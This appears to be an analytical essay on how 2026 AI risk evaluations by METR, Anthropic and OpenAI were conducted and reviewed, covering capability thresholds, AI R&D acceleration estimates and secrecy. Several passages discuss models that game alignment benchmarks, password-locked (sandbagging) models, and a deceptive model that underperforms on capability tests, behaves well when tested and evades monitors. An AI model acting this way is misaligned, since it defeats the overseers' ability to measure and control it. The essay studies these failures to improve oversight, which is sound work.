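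In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need more hard ones to do so from testing alone. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

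METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also reasoned that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement over earlier models, and that Anthropic had shared a small amount of evidence that supported this conclusion. But the trend would look the same if METR's elicitation had missed something in every model.

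The conclusion's wording also makes it easier to defend, because a few failures are enough to count against reliability. A model that succeeded at 99% of such tasks would have less than a 1% chance of failing three or more out of 38. So even a short test can show that a model is unreliable under a particular method, although a better scaffold might remove the errors. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said a more confident one would need more time, more testing and more information from the developer.

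The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment part of the August report, including the claim about covert capabilities. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

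On this view, an argument that was meant to rely on several parts relies mostly on inability. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, unless the other parts of the argument get stronger at least as fast.

By November, the question was whether Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research still held. The threshold, meant to give early warning, is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI assistance. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's public finding from August that research was significantly faster, though the company did not believe it was moving twice as fast. Anthropic also said it was less confident than in earlier reports. According to Axios, it explained this for Model 2 by saying that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases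 in capability.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version of the report, which METR had seen, was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

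AISI's warning about scores near a threshold applies here. If the best estimate is 1.97, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is 38% with a standard error of 0.1 and 46% with a standard error of 0.3. Whether the developer answers yes or no, the chance of being wrong is roughly even.

Better tests might not arrive in time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

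### What the critics object to

In 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly fail to support their conclusions, because the companies rarely explain why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. OpenAI has since addressed part of this objection. For each test of whether GPT-5.6 is Critical in biology, it states what level would cause concern and explains how it chose that level. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package genetic material. Sol scored 0.529, below the 0.600 level of concern. For hacking, OpenAI defines Critical and describes what Sol failed to do but gives no comparable number, so outsiders largely have to trust OpenAI about how far Sol is from Critical.

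Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of losing control of AI is too young for audits to settle much. Citing a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments on password-locked models, she adds that good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to game them. This objection applies to Anthropic's third step, the absence of serious signs.

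Secrecy makes these problems worse. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what an informed outsider concluded, which is valuable, but they can't check the reasoning. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it disagreed or were unsure about it.

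### Why developers may need less than proof

Developers can fairly reply that they have to decide whether the risk of using a model for the next few months is acceptable, not prove a claim about every possible method. They can base that decision on several imperfect kinds of evidence. If capability tests, alignment tests and monitoring each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it in only 1 in 1,000 cases.

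The weak point is the assumption that the methods fail independently, which explains why Anthropic puts covert capabilities first. A model good at deceiving its overseers could underperform on the capability tests, behave well in the alignment tests and avoid the monitors. If there is a 5% chance of such a model, the chance that all three methods fail together is at least 5%, or fifty times the figure above. Each method could still have an overall failure rate of 10%, so measuring them one at a time wouldn't reveal that they can fail together.

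Safety margins help when a developer acts before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in biology. They also make it less important exactly where a threshold is set. But a margin is only useful if crossing into it has consequences, and an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 leaves almost no margin.

If a developer reassesses a model regularly, a claim of inability only has to hold until the next assessment. A developer that reassesses every three to six months doesn't have to account for methods invented five years from now, as long as the weights stay secure and it can restrict the model if the next assessment goes badly. It can also learn from the model's use, as METR did with Opus 4.6.

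Reporting and review have to keep up with new models, and in 2026 they barely did. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR published its doubts about the research threshold sixteen weeks after that date, on 5 November, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime.
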